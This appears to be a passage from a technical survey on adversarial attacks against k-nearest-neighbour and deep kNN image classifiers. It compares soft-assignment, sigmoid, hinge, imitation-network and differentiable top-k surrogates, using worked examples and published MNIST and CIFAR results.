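In their experiments on digits and spam, a small decrease in $\gamma$ caused a large jump in the attack's success rate within 30 steps. They recommended narrower kernels as a defence. This advice is doubtful by later standards, since a narrower kernel may only mask the gradient.

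More recently, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* tested ordinary Gaussian kernel classifiers with PGD and the random-step method SPSA, and the results showed no sign of vanishing gradients. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a Gaussian support vector machine kept 77.3% accuracy under SPSA and 50.7% under PGD. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 78.5% and 72.3%. SPSA is a weak check for vanishing gradients, as it was with the hard error. Better evidence is that PGD reduced the support vector machine's accuracy to 0.00% at 55/255, which it could not have done if many test images had given it no usable gradient.

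This does not contradict Han and Rubinstein, whose problems arose with kernels much narrower than the gaps in the data. In the 2026 experiments, the kernel width was chosen for accuracy on clean images. When the width was varied, narrower Laplacian kernels (which use the plain distance instead of its square) generally gave higher robust accuracy, but for Gaussian kernels the effect depended on the dataset. An attacker using a soft kNN surrogate can choose a temperature outside the range where gradients vanish.

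### Temperature as a number of neighbours

The formula for $p$ does not contain $k$. Only the temperature controls how many stored examples have a real say. NCA has no separate temperature because the scale of $A$ has the same effect: doubling every entry of $A$ quadruples the squared distances, which is equivalent to dividing $T$ by four. Goldberger and colleagues therefore regarded the learned scale as an estimate of the best number of neighbours. They measured this number by the perplexity of the soft weights $w_i$, the shares of the total that each example receives:

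$$\text{effective number of neighbours}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i w_i\log w_i\Bigr).$$

The result is 5 if five examples share the weight equally, and close to 1 if one example has nearly all of it. Goldberger and colleagues noted that the weights drop off so quickly that the sums can be cut short. An attacker can likewise restrict the reference points to the closest few hundred.

The table gives values for the five-point example. The first three columns after the temperature are for the clean input at −1, and the last column gives the surrogate's boundary, where $p$ falls to one half.

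| $T$ | Effective neighbours | Slope of $-\log p$ | Slope of log-odds | Surrogate's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | $3\times10^{-10}$ | 20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 5.2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 1.7 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The true boundary of the 3-NN rule is at −0.7, and the surrogate's boundary is not close to it at any of these temperatures. The 3-NN rule misclassifies input 0, since two of the three closest examples are Bs. At $T=1$, however, $p$ is 0.67, so the surrogate classifies the input correctly. At $T=4$, $p$ is 0.47, so the surrogate misclassifies it, as the 3-NN rule does.

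As $T$ falls towards 0, all the weight goes to the closest example, and the boundary tends to 0.25, where a 1-NN classifier changes its answer. The log-odds multiplied by $T$ tends to the difference between the squared distances to the nearest example of each class. This difference is the function $g_1$, with slope 5, that served as a first attempt at a surrogate for this example. Raising $T$ helps only until it is a little above 4, where the boundary reaches its leftmost point, about −0.09, before moving back to the right. At $T=20$ the weights are almost equal, and class A holds most of the total only because it has three examples and class B has two.

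Matching the effective number of neighbours to $k$ does not fix this. At $T=2.6$ the clean input has an effective number of 3.0, but the boundary is at −0.04. The example at −1 holds 65% of the weight at the clean input, but could have at most a third in a vote among three. One close example of the input's class can therefore outweigh two farther examples of another class under soft assignment, even when those two would win the actual vote.

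The misplaced boundary hurts the attack less than it seems to, provided the attacker checks the real vote after each step. In one dimension the gradient only has to have the right sign, and it does at every temperature in the table. With a budget of 0.4, a gradient-sign attack moves the input from −1 to −0.6 and fools the classifier, although −0.6 is still on the safe side of the surrogate's boundary. An image can be changed in hundreds of directions, and the temperature affects which one the attack takes. At a very low temperature, the attack moves towards the single nearest wrong-class image, much like the guide-image attack on DkNN, and ignores the other neighbours it needs. At a very high temperature, it moves towards the average of all wrong-class images, which may resemble none of them.

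### The first soft-min attack

Attackers used soft assignment as early as 2016. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, wanted to know whether perturbations made for one kind of classifier also fool others, and they needed some for nearest neighbours. They took a 1-NN classifier and replaced the hard choice of the closest example with a soft-min:

$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2}\,Y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2}},$$

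where $Y_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of example $i$'s label and 0 elsewhere. The entry of $f(x)$ for the true class is $p$ at $T=1$. They then altered each image with a single step of the Fast Gradient Sign Method on this smooth classifier.

Their first experiment split the MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and used each set as the stored examples of a separate classifier. They altered all 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a step of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and tested the altered images on all five. They chose the step size to fool the targeted model almost every time, so the experiment did not measure the smallest perturbation that would work. Their second experiment used one nearest-neighbour classifier with all 50,000 training images and a step of 0.25, and tested the altered images on neural networks, decision trees and other models.

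Papernot and colleagues observed that perturbations made for one nearest-neighbour classifier worked less well on the other four, and that this drop was larger than for neural networks or logistic regression. They suggested that this could simply be because kNN is not differentiable. The gradient formula offers another explanation. At $T=1$, with image distances as large as those on MNIST, $m_{\text{own}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ lie close to the single nearest image on each side. A classifier with different stored images has different nearest ones, so a perturbation based on the first classifier's pair need not bring the input any closer to being misclassified by the second.

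The formula also shows that the single step brightens every pixel where the wrong-class mean is brighter than the own-class mean and darkens the rest, always by the full step. A pixel where the means differ by a millionth changes as much as one where they differ by 0.9. A fading gradient doesn't affect this unless it rounds to zero. After every pixel has changed by 0.3, though, the nearest stored images may be quite different ones, so later attacks recompute the weights as they go.

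### Upper bounds and the attacker

A smooth loss is justified for training a classifier if it is never smaller than the error, because a low loss then guarantees a low error. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that this justification fails when an attacker maximises the same loss. The loss can be high while the error is zero, so even the perturbation with the highest possible loss may leave the predicted label unchanged.

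Robey's example compares two possible outputs of a classifier, filled in here with soft kNN weights over ten classes. One perturbation leaves a weight of 0.11 on the true class, 0.09 on a second class and 0.10 on each of the remaining eight. The true class still has the most weight, and $-\log p$ is 2.21. Another perturbation leaves 0.49 on the true class and 0.51 on a single wrong one, which changes the label, but $-\log p$ is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises $-\log p$ therefore picks the first perturbation and fails. The log-odds $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ leads to the same mistake because it also pools all the wrong classes, so removing the fading factor does not help.

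Robey's solution is to give the attacker a separate objective, the margin of each wrong class $j$ over the true class:

$$M_j(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x).$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so it errs when some $M_j$ is positive. Robey proves that maximising $M_j$ over both the perturbation and $j$ is equivalent to maximising the error. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the perturbation that attains it changes the label, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the budget does. The attacker runs one gradient search per wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this attack, called BETA, matched AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. BETA used 30 iterations and one restart, while AutoAttack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The proof concerns the true maximum, but a gradient search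 may stop at a lower local maximum.

For soft assignment, the natural score is $f_j=\log S_j$, the logarithm of the total weight on class $j$. The margin is $\log(S_j/S_{\text{own}})$, and its gradient is $\frac2T(m_j-m_{\text{own}})$. This gradient has no fading factor and leads towards one class instead of a blend of nine. In the ten-class example, the largest margin is −0.10 for the first perturbation and 0.04 for the second, so the attacker now prefers the one that works. With two classes, the margin is the log-odds again.

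Robey's equivalence applies to the classifier whose scores enter the margin. Here that is the soft classifier, so the equivalence guarantees nothing about the real vote. Vote counts could serve as the scores, but their margin is piecewise constant, like the hard error.

Because of the same mismatch, the loss does not give the defender an upper bound on the error of the kNN rule. When the soft classifier errs, $p$ is at most one half, so $-\log p$ divided by $\log 2$ is at least 1 and bounds the soft classifier's error from above. But at input 0 in the five-point example, the hard error is 1, while $-\log p$ at $T=1$ is 0.40, or 0.58 after the division. At −0.69, just past the true boundary, the hard error is still 1, but $-\log p$ is 0.015 at $T=1$ and about $8\times10^{-9}$ at $T=0.25$. Since the loss at an input that kNN misclassifies can be arbitrarily small, no constant factor can turn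 $-\log p$ into an upper bound for every temperature.

For $k=1$, the loss has a weak lower bound when the classifier is wrong. If the closest stored example has the wrong label, its weight is at least as large as that of any own-class example. With $n_{\text{own}}$ own-class examples, $p$ is then at most $n_{\text{own}}/(n_{\text{own}}+1)$, and $-\log p$ is at least $\log(1+1/n_{\text{own}})$. With 5,000 own-class images this minimum is about 0.0002, so a defender would have to push the loss on an input below that value to be certain that the classifier labels it correctly. For $k=3$ there is no such bound, because one own-class example very close to the input can hold almost all the soft weight while the next two examples, both from another class, win the vote.

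## Surrogates that count neighbours within a radius

Soft assignment lets one very close stored example outweigh several others. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack uses a surrogate that limits each example to one vote. A stored example votes if its distance from the input is at most the radius $\eta$, which is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Each example's vote is a step function of its distance, equal to 1 up to this radius and 0 beyond it, and an attacker can replace the step with a smooth curve.

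### From a step to a sigmoid

An attacker could minimise a weighted sum of squared distances, which pulls the input towards wrong-class examples and pushes it away from examples of its own class. Sitawarin and Wagner considered this objective but objected that it treats all the examples alike. An example far outside the radius has no vote, and moving the input closer to one already inside doesn't add a vote. The slides for their talk on the attack, *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), show an input with five wrong-class examples nearby. Getting close to two of them would be enough to win a vote among three, but it is hard to know in advance which two.

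They therefore pass each distance through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-\alpha u})$, and solve

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\sigma\bigl(\|x_i-(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the reference points and $x+\delta$ must be a valid image. The sigmoid is close to 0 for an example well inside the radius and close to 1 for one well outside, so it measures the absence of a vote. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for examples of the class that the attacker is aiming for and −1 for examples of the true class. Minimising the sum brings target-class examples inside the radius and drives true-class examples out.

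The steepness $\alpha$ acts as an inverse temperature, and the curve approaches the step as $\alpha$ grows. Sitawarin and Wagner set it to 4 and made little effort to tune it. With $d_i$ for the distance to example $i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the value of its sigmoid, the gradient of one term is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\sigma_i=\alpha\,\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)\,\frac{x+\delta-x_i}{d_i}.$$

A descent step moves the input straight towards a target-class example. The pull is strongest when the example is exactly at the radius, where a small move can change whether it counts as a neighbour. For $\alpha=4$, the pull falls from 1 at the radius to 0.42 half a unit away and 0.07 a full unit away, on either side.

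An example's soft vote $1-\sigma_i$ cannot exceed 1, however close the example is. In the five-point example, take the input −0.69, just past the true boundary, and set the radius to 2.29, the distance to its third-nearest neighbour. At $\alpha=4$, the soft votes add up to 1.77 for class A and 1.10 for class B. A still wins incorrectly because the A examples at −3 and −3.2, just outside the radius, receive partial votes. At $\alpha=40$, the totals are 1.31 for A and 1.48 for B, so B wins, as it does in the real count.

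However, a steep sigmoid has the same drawback as a low temperature. At the clean input, where the radius is 2.2, the combined pull towards the two B examples is 1.27 at $\alpha=4$ but only 0.00025 at $\alpha=40$.

### Reference points and radius in the 2019 attack

Sitawarin and Wagner's attack first targets the wrong class whose average training image is closest to the input. Its reference points are the $m$ examples of that class closest to the clean input, and they stay fixed throughout the attack. Every weight is therefore 1, so the formula's negative weights are never used and nothing pushes the input away from its own class. Against DkNN, the attack uses 75 reference points, chosen by distance in the first layer, and sums the sigmoids over all layers, with a separate radius for each.

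The radius should change as the input moves, but recomputing it takes a neighbour search at every step. Sitawarin and Wagner instead used a single value, the distance from a training example to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, averaged over the training set. (Their 2020 paper describes the earlier attack differently, with the clean input's own $k$-th-neighbour distance as the radius.)

An average radius can be far off for a particular input. In the five-point example, the average is 4.16 if stored examples are not counted as their own neighbours, but the clean input's third neighbour is 2.2 away. Both B examples are within 4.16 of the clean input, so the surrogate treats them as voters when they are not, and at $\alpha=4$ its pull towards them is about a hundredth of what it would be with a radius of 2.2.

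The attack keeps each pixel within its limits by writing the pixel's value as a hyperbolic tangent, scaled to the allowed range, and optimising the number inside the tangent. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this enforces both the budget and the valid brightness range. Adam runs for 400 steps, and the attack checks the real vote only at steps 320, 360 and 400.

### What the 2019 attack did on MNIST

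Sitawarin and Wagner tested a plain kNN classifier on pixels and a DkNN with four layers, both with $k=75$ and cosine distance. Each classifier had 60,000 training images. Setting aside 750 test images to calibrate the DkNN left 9,250.

They compared the sigmoid attack with simpler ones. The "mean attack" moves the input in a straight line towards the average image of the nearest wrong class until the label changes. The "naive attack" moves it towards the average of just enough nearby wrong-class examples to form a majority. For DkNN, the main baseline was Papernot and McDaniel's guide-image attack. The lengths in the table are averages over successful perturbations, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.2.

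| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kNN | none | 95.74% | – |
| Plain kNN | mean | 5.89% | 8.61 |
| Plain kNN | naive | 78.34% | 8.60 |
| Plain kNN | sigmoid, $\ell_2$ | 9.89% | 6.57 |
| Plain kNN | sigmoid, $\ell_\infty$ | 85.14% | 5.28 |
| DkNN | none | 98.83% | – |
| DkNN | mean | 13.13% | 4.41 |
| DkNN | guide image, $\ell_2$ | 16.02% | 3.46 |
| DkNN | guide image, $\ell_\infty$ | 88.91% | 2.66 |
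| DkNN | sigmoid, $\ell_2$ | 0.00% | 2.16 |
| DkNN | sigmoid, $\ell_\infty$ | 17.44% | 3.48 |

On plain kNN, the sigmoid attack succeeded on slightly fewer images than the mean attack, but its perturbations were about a quarter smaller. The naive attack's poor result surprised Sitawarin and Wagner, and suggested to them that the choice of examples to move towards matters a great deal.

The 85.14% under the $\ell_\infty$ budget is weak evidence of robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the budget of 0.2 was too small and that $\ell_\infty$ was a poor match for a classifier that relies on Euclidean distance. The perturbation lengths support the first suspicion. The few successful perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.6 that the budget allows. Those from the $\ell_2$ attack, which had no such limit, averaged 6.57.

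DkNN was much easier to fool than plain kNN, even though it was more accurate on unaltered images. The $\ell_2$ version of the sigmoid attack succeeded on every image with perturbations a third as long as those for plain kNN. To compare it fairly with the guide-image attack, Sitawarin and Wagner set a penalty that held both attacks to an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.48. DkNN's accuracy was 50.04% under the guide-image attack and 0.59% under the sigmoid attack. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the sigmoid attack reduced accuracy to zero. The guide-image attack's low success rate on MNIST was therefore largely due to a weakness in that attack, as Sitawarin and Wagner had argued.

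Papernot and McDaniel had hoped that the early layers would keep the vote correct under attack. Sitawarin and Wagner show the neighbours of a handwritten six that their attacks made the classifier label as a five. Most of its neighbours in the first layer were still sixes, but almost all of those in the last layer were fives. Correct neighbours in one layer cannot preserve the prediction once most neighbours in the later layers come from the wrong class.

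Credibility scores identified only some of the adversarial images. Successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations at a budget of 0.2 had a mean credibility of 0.10, compared with 0.66 for unaltered images. If DkNN rejects every input with a credibility below 0.1, its accuracy on unaltered images falls to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial images still pass. At a budget of 0.3, 43% pass. Although the attack did not optimise for credibility, its images reached a mean credibility of 0.38 under the $\ell_2$ limit of 3.48.

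Wang and colleagues later used this attack as a baseline on CIFAR-10.

### The 2020 revision, change by change

A year later Sitawarin and Wagner judged their attack far from optimal and rebuilt it as a search for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation. The new objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl\{w_i\bigl(\|x_i-(x+\delta)\|_2^2-\eta^2\bigr)+\Delta,\;0\bigr\}+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

A hinge, a function that is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line, has since replaced the sigmoid. A wrong-class reference point adds to the loss only while it is outside the radius, and an own-class one only while it is inside. The hinge avoids a numerical problem with the sigmoid, whose exponential overflows or underflows when distances are large. This didn't matter for cosine distance, which is bounded, but it does for Euclidean distances between raw images. If every coordinate in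 the five-point example is ten times as large, the sigmoid's pull at the clean input drops from 1.27 to 0.000025, while the hinge's pull becomes ten times stronger.

The hinge also pulls towards each example in proportion to its distance. A remote reference point that would have had little effect under the sigmoid now has the strongest pull, so the choice of reference points matters more.

The constant $\Delta$ is a small gap, such as 0.00001. Without it, the loss could reach zero when own-class and wrong-class reference points are all exactly at the radius, and the label would depend on how the classifier breaks ties. The gap makes the attack continue until the wrong-class points are slightly closer than the own-class points.

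The new attack recomputes the radius and the reference points every $p$ steps because values that suit the clean input fit less well as the input moves. The table shows this for the five-point example when the radius stays at its clean value of 2.2.

| Input | Real votes, A to B | Examples within 2.2, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
| −0.9 | 3 to 0 | 2 to 0 |
| −0.75 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 0 |
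| −0.65 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| −0.6 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

As the input moves away from its original neighbours, fewer than three examples remain inside the fixed radius. Both B examples count only once the input reaches −0.6, which would require a perturbation of 0.4 when 0.3 is enough to change the vote. At −0.7 the third neighbour is 2.3 away, so a radius recomputed there includes the example at 1.6 as soon as the input passes −0.7, and the surrogate recovers the true boundary. Checking the real vote at every step would also reveal the change at −0.7, but the 2019 attack checked only three times. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend a value of $p$ between about 10 and 100, since updating at every step takes a lot of computation.

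In the new attack, half of the $m$ reference points are the nearest examples from the input's true class. They have a weight of −1 and push the input away while they are inside the radius. The old attack only pulled the input towards one wrong class, so the input could move close to true-class examples that the loss ignored. Because the new attack refreshes its list of reference points, the list can also include true-class examples that the input approaches later.

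The next change deals with the local minima that a neural network adds to the loss, which random noise at the starting point did not fully solve. The new attack runs once from the clean input and again from each of the $q$ nearest training examples that the classifier assigns to another class. Those later runs start from a point that is already classified differently, so the optimiser only has to bring it closer to the clean input. More starts make the attack stronger but increase the running time in proportion.

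The last main change is to $m$, the number of reference points. A larger $m$ helps the attack escape local minima, but the extra conditions can make the perturbation larger. The attack can start with a large $m$ and lower it after each success until it reaches $k$ for even $k$ or $k+1$ for odd $k$. Sitawarin and Wagner note that at that final value, a hinge loss of zero guarantees a misclassification.

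The converse of the guarantee does not hold. An input can be misclassified while the loss is still above zero, because a loss of zero requires every vote to go to other classes, with even the nearest own-class examples outside the radius. In the five-point example, class B has only two members, so at least one A always votes and the loss never reaches zero, yet the input is misclassified from −0.7 onwards. The attack therefore checks the real vote periodically and saves the shortest perturbation that has worked so far.

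Sitawarin and Wagner compared the two attacks as wholes, so their results do not show how much each change contributed. On plain kNN with $k$ above 1, the new attack took less than 1% as long as Yang and colleagues' approximate cell search. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues later used the new attack to set the starting bound for a geometric search in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*.

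### Defences under the stronger attack

The weakness of the old attack had already misled its designers, Sitawarin and Wagner. In June 2019, their paper *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) proposed running kNN on a single layer of a network, and reported that an attacker needed a mean $\ell_2$ perturbation of 3.07 to fool it on MNIST. They measured this with a simpler relative of the 2019 attack, one that had no radius and pulled the features towards 100 wrong-class examples. They have since withdrawn the paper.

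Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 evaluation covered this single-layer scheme with $k=5$, DkNN with $k=75$ in each of four layers, and a defence by Dubey and colleagues. Dubey's defence pools the outputs of several layers, compresses them to 64 numbers and averages the network's class scores for the 50 nearest training examples. Each scheme was run on features from both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The two right-hand columns give the mean $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation each attack needed, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

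| Classifier | Features | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kNN, $k=5$ | pixels | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | ordinary | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN | adversarially trained | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer kNN | ordinary | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single-layer kNN | adversarially trained | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | ordinary | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
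| Dubey and colleagues | adversarially trained | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

The new attack succeeded on every input. The old one failed on 3% of inputs for plain kNN, and on 6% and 3% for the two single-layer classifiers.

For comparison, Sitawarin and Wagner used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack the two networks without any kNN stage. Fooling the ordinary network took a mean perturbation of 1.40, and fooling the adversarially trained one took 2.83. The old attack would have made plain kNN and the single-layer scheme on adversarially trained features look more robust than the adversarially trained network. Under the new attack, none of the seven classifiers reaches 2.83, and Dubey and colleagues' scheme on ordinary features falls below the ordinary network's 1.40.

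Any attack of this kind gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, for both the networks and the kNN classifiers. The adversarially trained network leads DkNN by 0.37 on the same kind of features. A better attack on the kNN classifiers would widen the network's lead over them, while a better attack on the network could narrow it.

Adversarially trained features helped all three schemes, possibly because they move less when the image changes slightly. In the withdrawn paper, Sitawarin and Wagner estimated how far a tiny change to an MNIST image can move the features in a network's third layer. The average was 26 times the size of the change for an ordinary network and 1.8 times for one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. This measurement doesn't depend on the faulty attack, but it is only a rough guide to robustness because it ignores how far apart the stored examples are in each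 feature space.

Adding kNN may still be worthwhile for clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network alone classified 96.47% of unaltered images correctly. All three schemes did better on adversarially trained features, and the single-layer version reached 98.71%. However, the perturbation needed to fool that version was about a fifth smaller than the one needed to fool the network alone.

All these figures come from the first 100 MNIST test images that each classifier labelled correctly, so small differences such as 2.46 against 2.40 mean little. Sitawarin and Wagner decline to conclude that Dubey and colleagues' defence fails in general. Dubey and colleagues built it for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and tested it with weaker attacks than the 2020 one, so its true robustness on ImageNet is unknown.

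Another open question is whether an attacker can fool DkNN with high credibility. The smallest successful perturbations give the target class only a narrow lead in the vote, and their credibility is very low. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore changed the attack to save an image only if nearly all its neighbours belonged to the target class. When at least about 98% did, credibility was at least 0.275 and the mean perturbation grew from 1.75 to 3.39. When all of them did, credibility was 1 and the mean perturbation was 4.03. Changes of this size are plainly visible and contain features of the target digit, so Sitawarin and Wagner suggested that credibility could be a good filter for $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST.

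Such a filter, with a threshold just above 0.275, would reject roughly a quarter of unaltered images. Two per cent of DkNN's 300 neighbours is six, and a credibility of 0.275 means that 27.5% of the calibration digits had at least six dissenting neighbours. The perturbations may also be longer than necessary, since Sitawarin and Wagner changed only the rule for saving an image. They acknowledge that a better attack, or more suitable reference points, might reach high credibility with smaller changes.

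## Other differentiable stand-ins for the kNN rule

Soft assignment does not use $k$, and the sigmoid attack uses it only through a radius that the attacker has to keep up to date. Other stand-ins approximate the vote among exactly $k$ neighbours, either by training a network to imitate it or by making the selection step differentiable.

### An imitation network

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, trained a small network to output what the kNN rule outputs. It is a single fully connected layer that reads the features of one hidden layer of the target network. For each input $x$, let $\pi_c(x)$ be the share of the $k$ neighbours with label $c$, $t$ the label that kNN returns, and $q_c(x)$ the imitation's estimate of the share. The training loss is

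$$\sum_x\Bigl[-\lambda\log q_t(x)+\sum_c\pi_c(x)\log\frac{\pi_c(x)}{q_c(x)}\Bigr],\qquad\lambda=0.3.$$

The first term rewards the right label, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of shares agree. Li and colleagues added the second term because DkNN sums votes over layers, so a 40–35 vote and a 75–0 vote have different effects even though they give the same label. They also argued that an imitation trained on labels alone would learn the same parameters as the network's own classifier.

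The attack then runs ordinary gradient-sign steps on the imitation's output. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with $k=75$. Each cell lists the accuracy left after the plain attack on the network, then after the attack on an imitation trained with the label loss, and then after the attack on one trained with both losses.

| Classifier | Data | One step (FGSM) | Repeated steps (BIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
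| kNN | MNIST | 44.48 / 15.79 / 15.28 | 2.14 / 1.42 / 1.03 |
| kNN | SVHN | 23.59 / 19.05 / 16.37 | 15.26 / 12.87 / 9.28 |
| kNN | Fashion-MNIST | 23.23 / 17.85 / 11.87 | 5.82 / 9.66 / 7.54 |
| DkNN | MNIST | 54.90 / 28.57 / 28.08 | 16.80 / 6.49 / 5.97 |
| DkNN | SVHN | 28.60 / 22.89 / 19.94 | 17.90 / 13.98 / 10.23 |
| DkNN | Fashion-MNIST | 31.65 / 30.38 / 24.65 | 16.28 / 14.87 / 12.88 |

The imitation and the divergence both help in almost every case. On MNIST, nearly all the gain comes from using an imitation at all, while on the other two datasets the divergence adds 2 to 6 points. The exception is kNN on Fashion-MNIST, where plain BIM, which ignores kNN, reduced accuracy to 5.82% and the full method reduced it only to 7.54%.

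Li and colleagues also compare their attack with Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack. On MNIST, they report a DkNN accuracy of 5.71% (5.97% in their results table) at a mean $\ell_2$ length of 1.49, against 17.44% at 3.48 for the earlier attack. The length of 1.49 is surprisingly short, which makes it harder to trust than the accuracy figures. Li and colleagues took their attack settings from Papernot and McDaniel, who allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on MNIST. Changing just 36 of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a length of 1.5, and gradient-sign steps usually change far more pixels than that. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack, which searches specifically for short perturbations, needed a length of 1.75 on a similar DkNN.

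DkNN's credibility score was a weak defence against the attack. A threshold of 0.5 would reject 71% of the adversarial images but also 48% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues found that the attack did not work particularly well on a harder target, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

### Where imitation breaks

The vote shares are constant within each order-$k$ Voronoi cell, so a network that imitated them perfectly would have zero gradient almost everywhere and be useless to an attacker. The useful gradient comes from where the small network smooths over the jumps between cells. Neither training loss includes the network's gradient with respect to its input, so training doesn't force that gradient to point towards the nearest cell wall.

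The five-point example shows how far the imitation's boundary can be from the true one. Suppose the imitation is a single logistic unit, $q_B(x)=1/(1+e^{-a(x-c)})$, trained on the five stored examples with Li and colleagues' loss, counting each example among its own three neighbours. The best fit, with $a\approx3.1$ and $c\approx1.2$, labels all five examples as the 3-NN rule does, but its boundary is at 1.2 and the true one is at −0.7. No training input lies between −1 and 1.5, so any boundary in that gap would match the labels equally well.

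In one dimension the slope at least has the right sign. An image has hundreds of dimensions, and training on clean images gives the imitation little information about the regions between classes that an attack passes through. On clean test images, Li and colleagues' imitations were within 0.7 percentage points of kNN's accuracy on all three datasets. The failure on Fashion-MNIST appeared only with repeated steps. After a single step, the imitation was well ahead of the plain attack (11.87% against 23.23%). Li and colleagues do not explain this, but we would expect it if the imitation's slopes get worse as the input moves away from the training data. An attacker could try to fix this by also training on points between the classes, since the real rule gives vote shares for any input.

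### Selecting the k nearest softly

Plötz and Roth (2018), in *Neural Nearest Neighbors Networks*, smoothed the selection itself, for use in image denoising. Their method picks a neighbour with a softmax, reduces that neighbour's score, and repeats until it has made $k$ picks. With $d_i$ for the distance to stored example $i$, and squared distances to match soft assignment,

$$\alpha_i^{(1)}=-d_i^2,\qquad w_i^{(j)}=\frac{e^{\alpha_i^{(j)}/T}}{\sum_m e^{\alpha_m^{(j)}/T}},\qquad \alpha_i^{(j+1)}=\alpha_i^{(j)}+\log\bigl(1-w_i^{(j)}\bigr).$$

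An example with weight near 1 in one round gets a very negative score in the next. As $T$ falls to zero, the $k$ rounds pick exactly the $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k=1$, the method is soft assignment. For a classifier, example $i$'s soft vote is the sum $v_i=\sum_j w_i^{(j)}$, and the own-class probability $p$ is the total own-class vote divided by $k$.

At $T=0.25$ and $k=3$, this moves the boundary in the five-point example to −0.68, compared with 0.24 under soft assignment. The slope of $-\log p$ at the clean input rises from $3\times10^{-10}$ to 0.06. The first vote goes to the example at −1 and the second mostly to the one at −3. The third then depends on the examples at −3.2 and 1.5, the pair that a small move affects. At $T=1$ the reduction is too weak, and at the input −0.7 the example at −1 receives 1.84 of the three votes.

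Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*, treat selection as a shipping problem. Each of the $n$ examples holds an equal amount of mass, and there is room for $k$ examples' worth in a "selected" bin and for the rest in a "rejected" bin. The cheapest plan sends the $k$ smallest distances to the first bin, and an entropy penalty makes the plan vary smoothly. With only two bins, the smoothed plan reduces to

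$$v_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_i^2-\theta)/T}},\qquad\text{with }\theta\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i v_i=k.$$

This resembles the 2019 attack's sigmoid, with a radius that corrects itself as the input moves. No example can hold more than one vote, and the votes always add up to $k$. Writing $f_i=v_i(1-v_i)$, the gradient also takes the moving threshold into account:

$$\nabla v_i=\frac{f_i}{T}\bigl(\nabla\theta-\nabla d_i^2\bigr),\qquad \nabla\theta=\frac{\sum_m f_m\nabla d_m^2}{\sum_m f_m}.$$

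In the five-point example at $T=0.25$, the boundary is at −0.69 and $-\log p$ has a slope of 0.37 at the clean input. At $T=1$ the slope roughly doubles to 0.72, but the boundary moves to −0.53. The slope can still become very small if all $k$ neighbours share the input's label and the next rival is much further away, because every $f_i$ that matters is then tiny. This effect depends on how much further away the rival is than the $k$-th neighbour, whereas with soft assignment it depends on how much further away the rival is than the first.

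Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their smoothed plan that is proportional to the smoothing and inversely proportional to the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th scores. The attack moves towards a Voronoi wall, where the gap is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee there. The bound is too pessimistic in the five-point example, because the two examples tied for third place get equal votes.

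Sorting relaxations compute a soft order of all the candidates, which is more than an attacker needs. *NeuralSort*, the method of *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations* (2019), fills an $n\times n$ matrix for $n$ candidates. For 60,000 stored images, that is 3.6 billion entries, or 14 gigabytes in single precision. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) timed a forward pass with NeuralSort at 0.010 seconds for 100 candidates and 3.694 seconds for 5,000. *SoftSort* (2020) is a simpler sorting operator, also tested inside a kNN classifier, but it needs an $n\times n$ matrix too.

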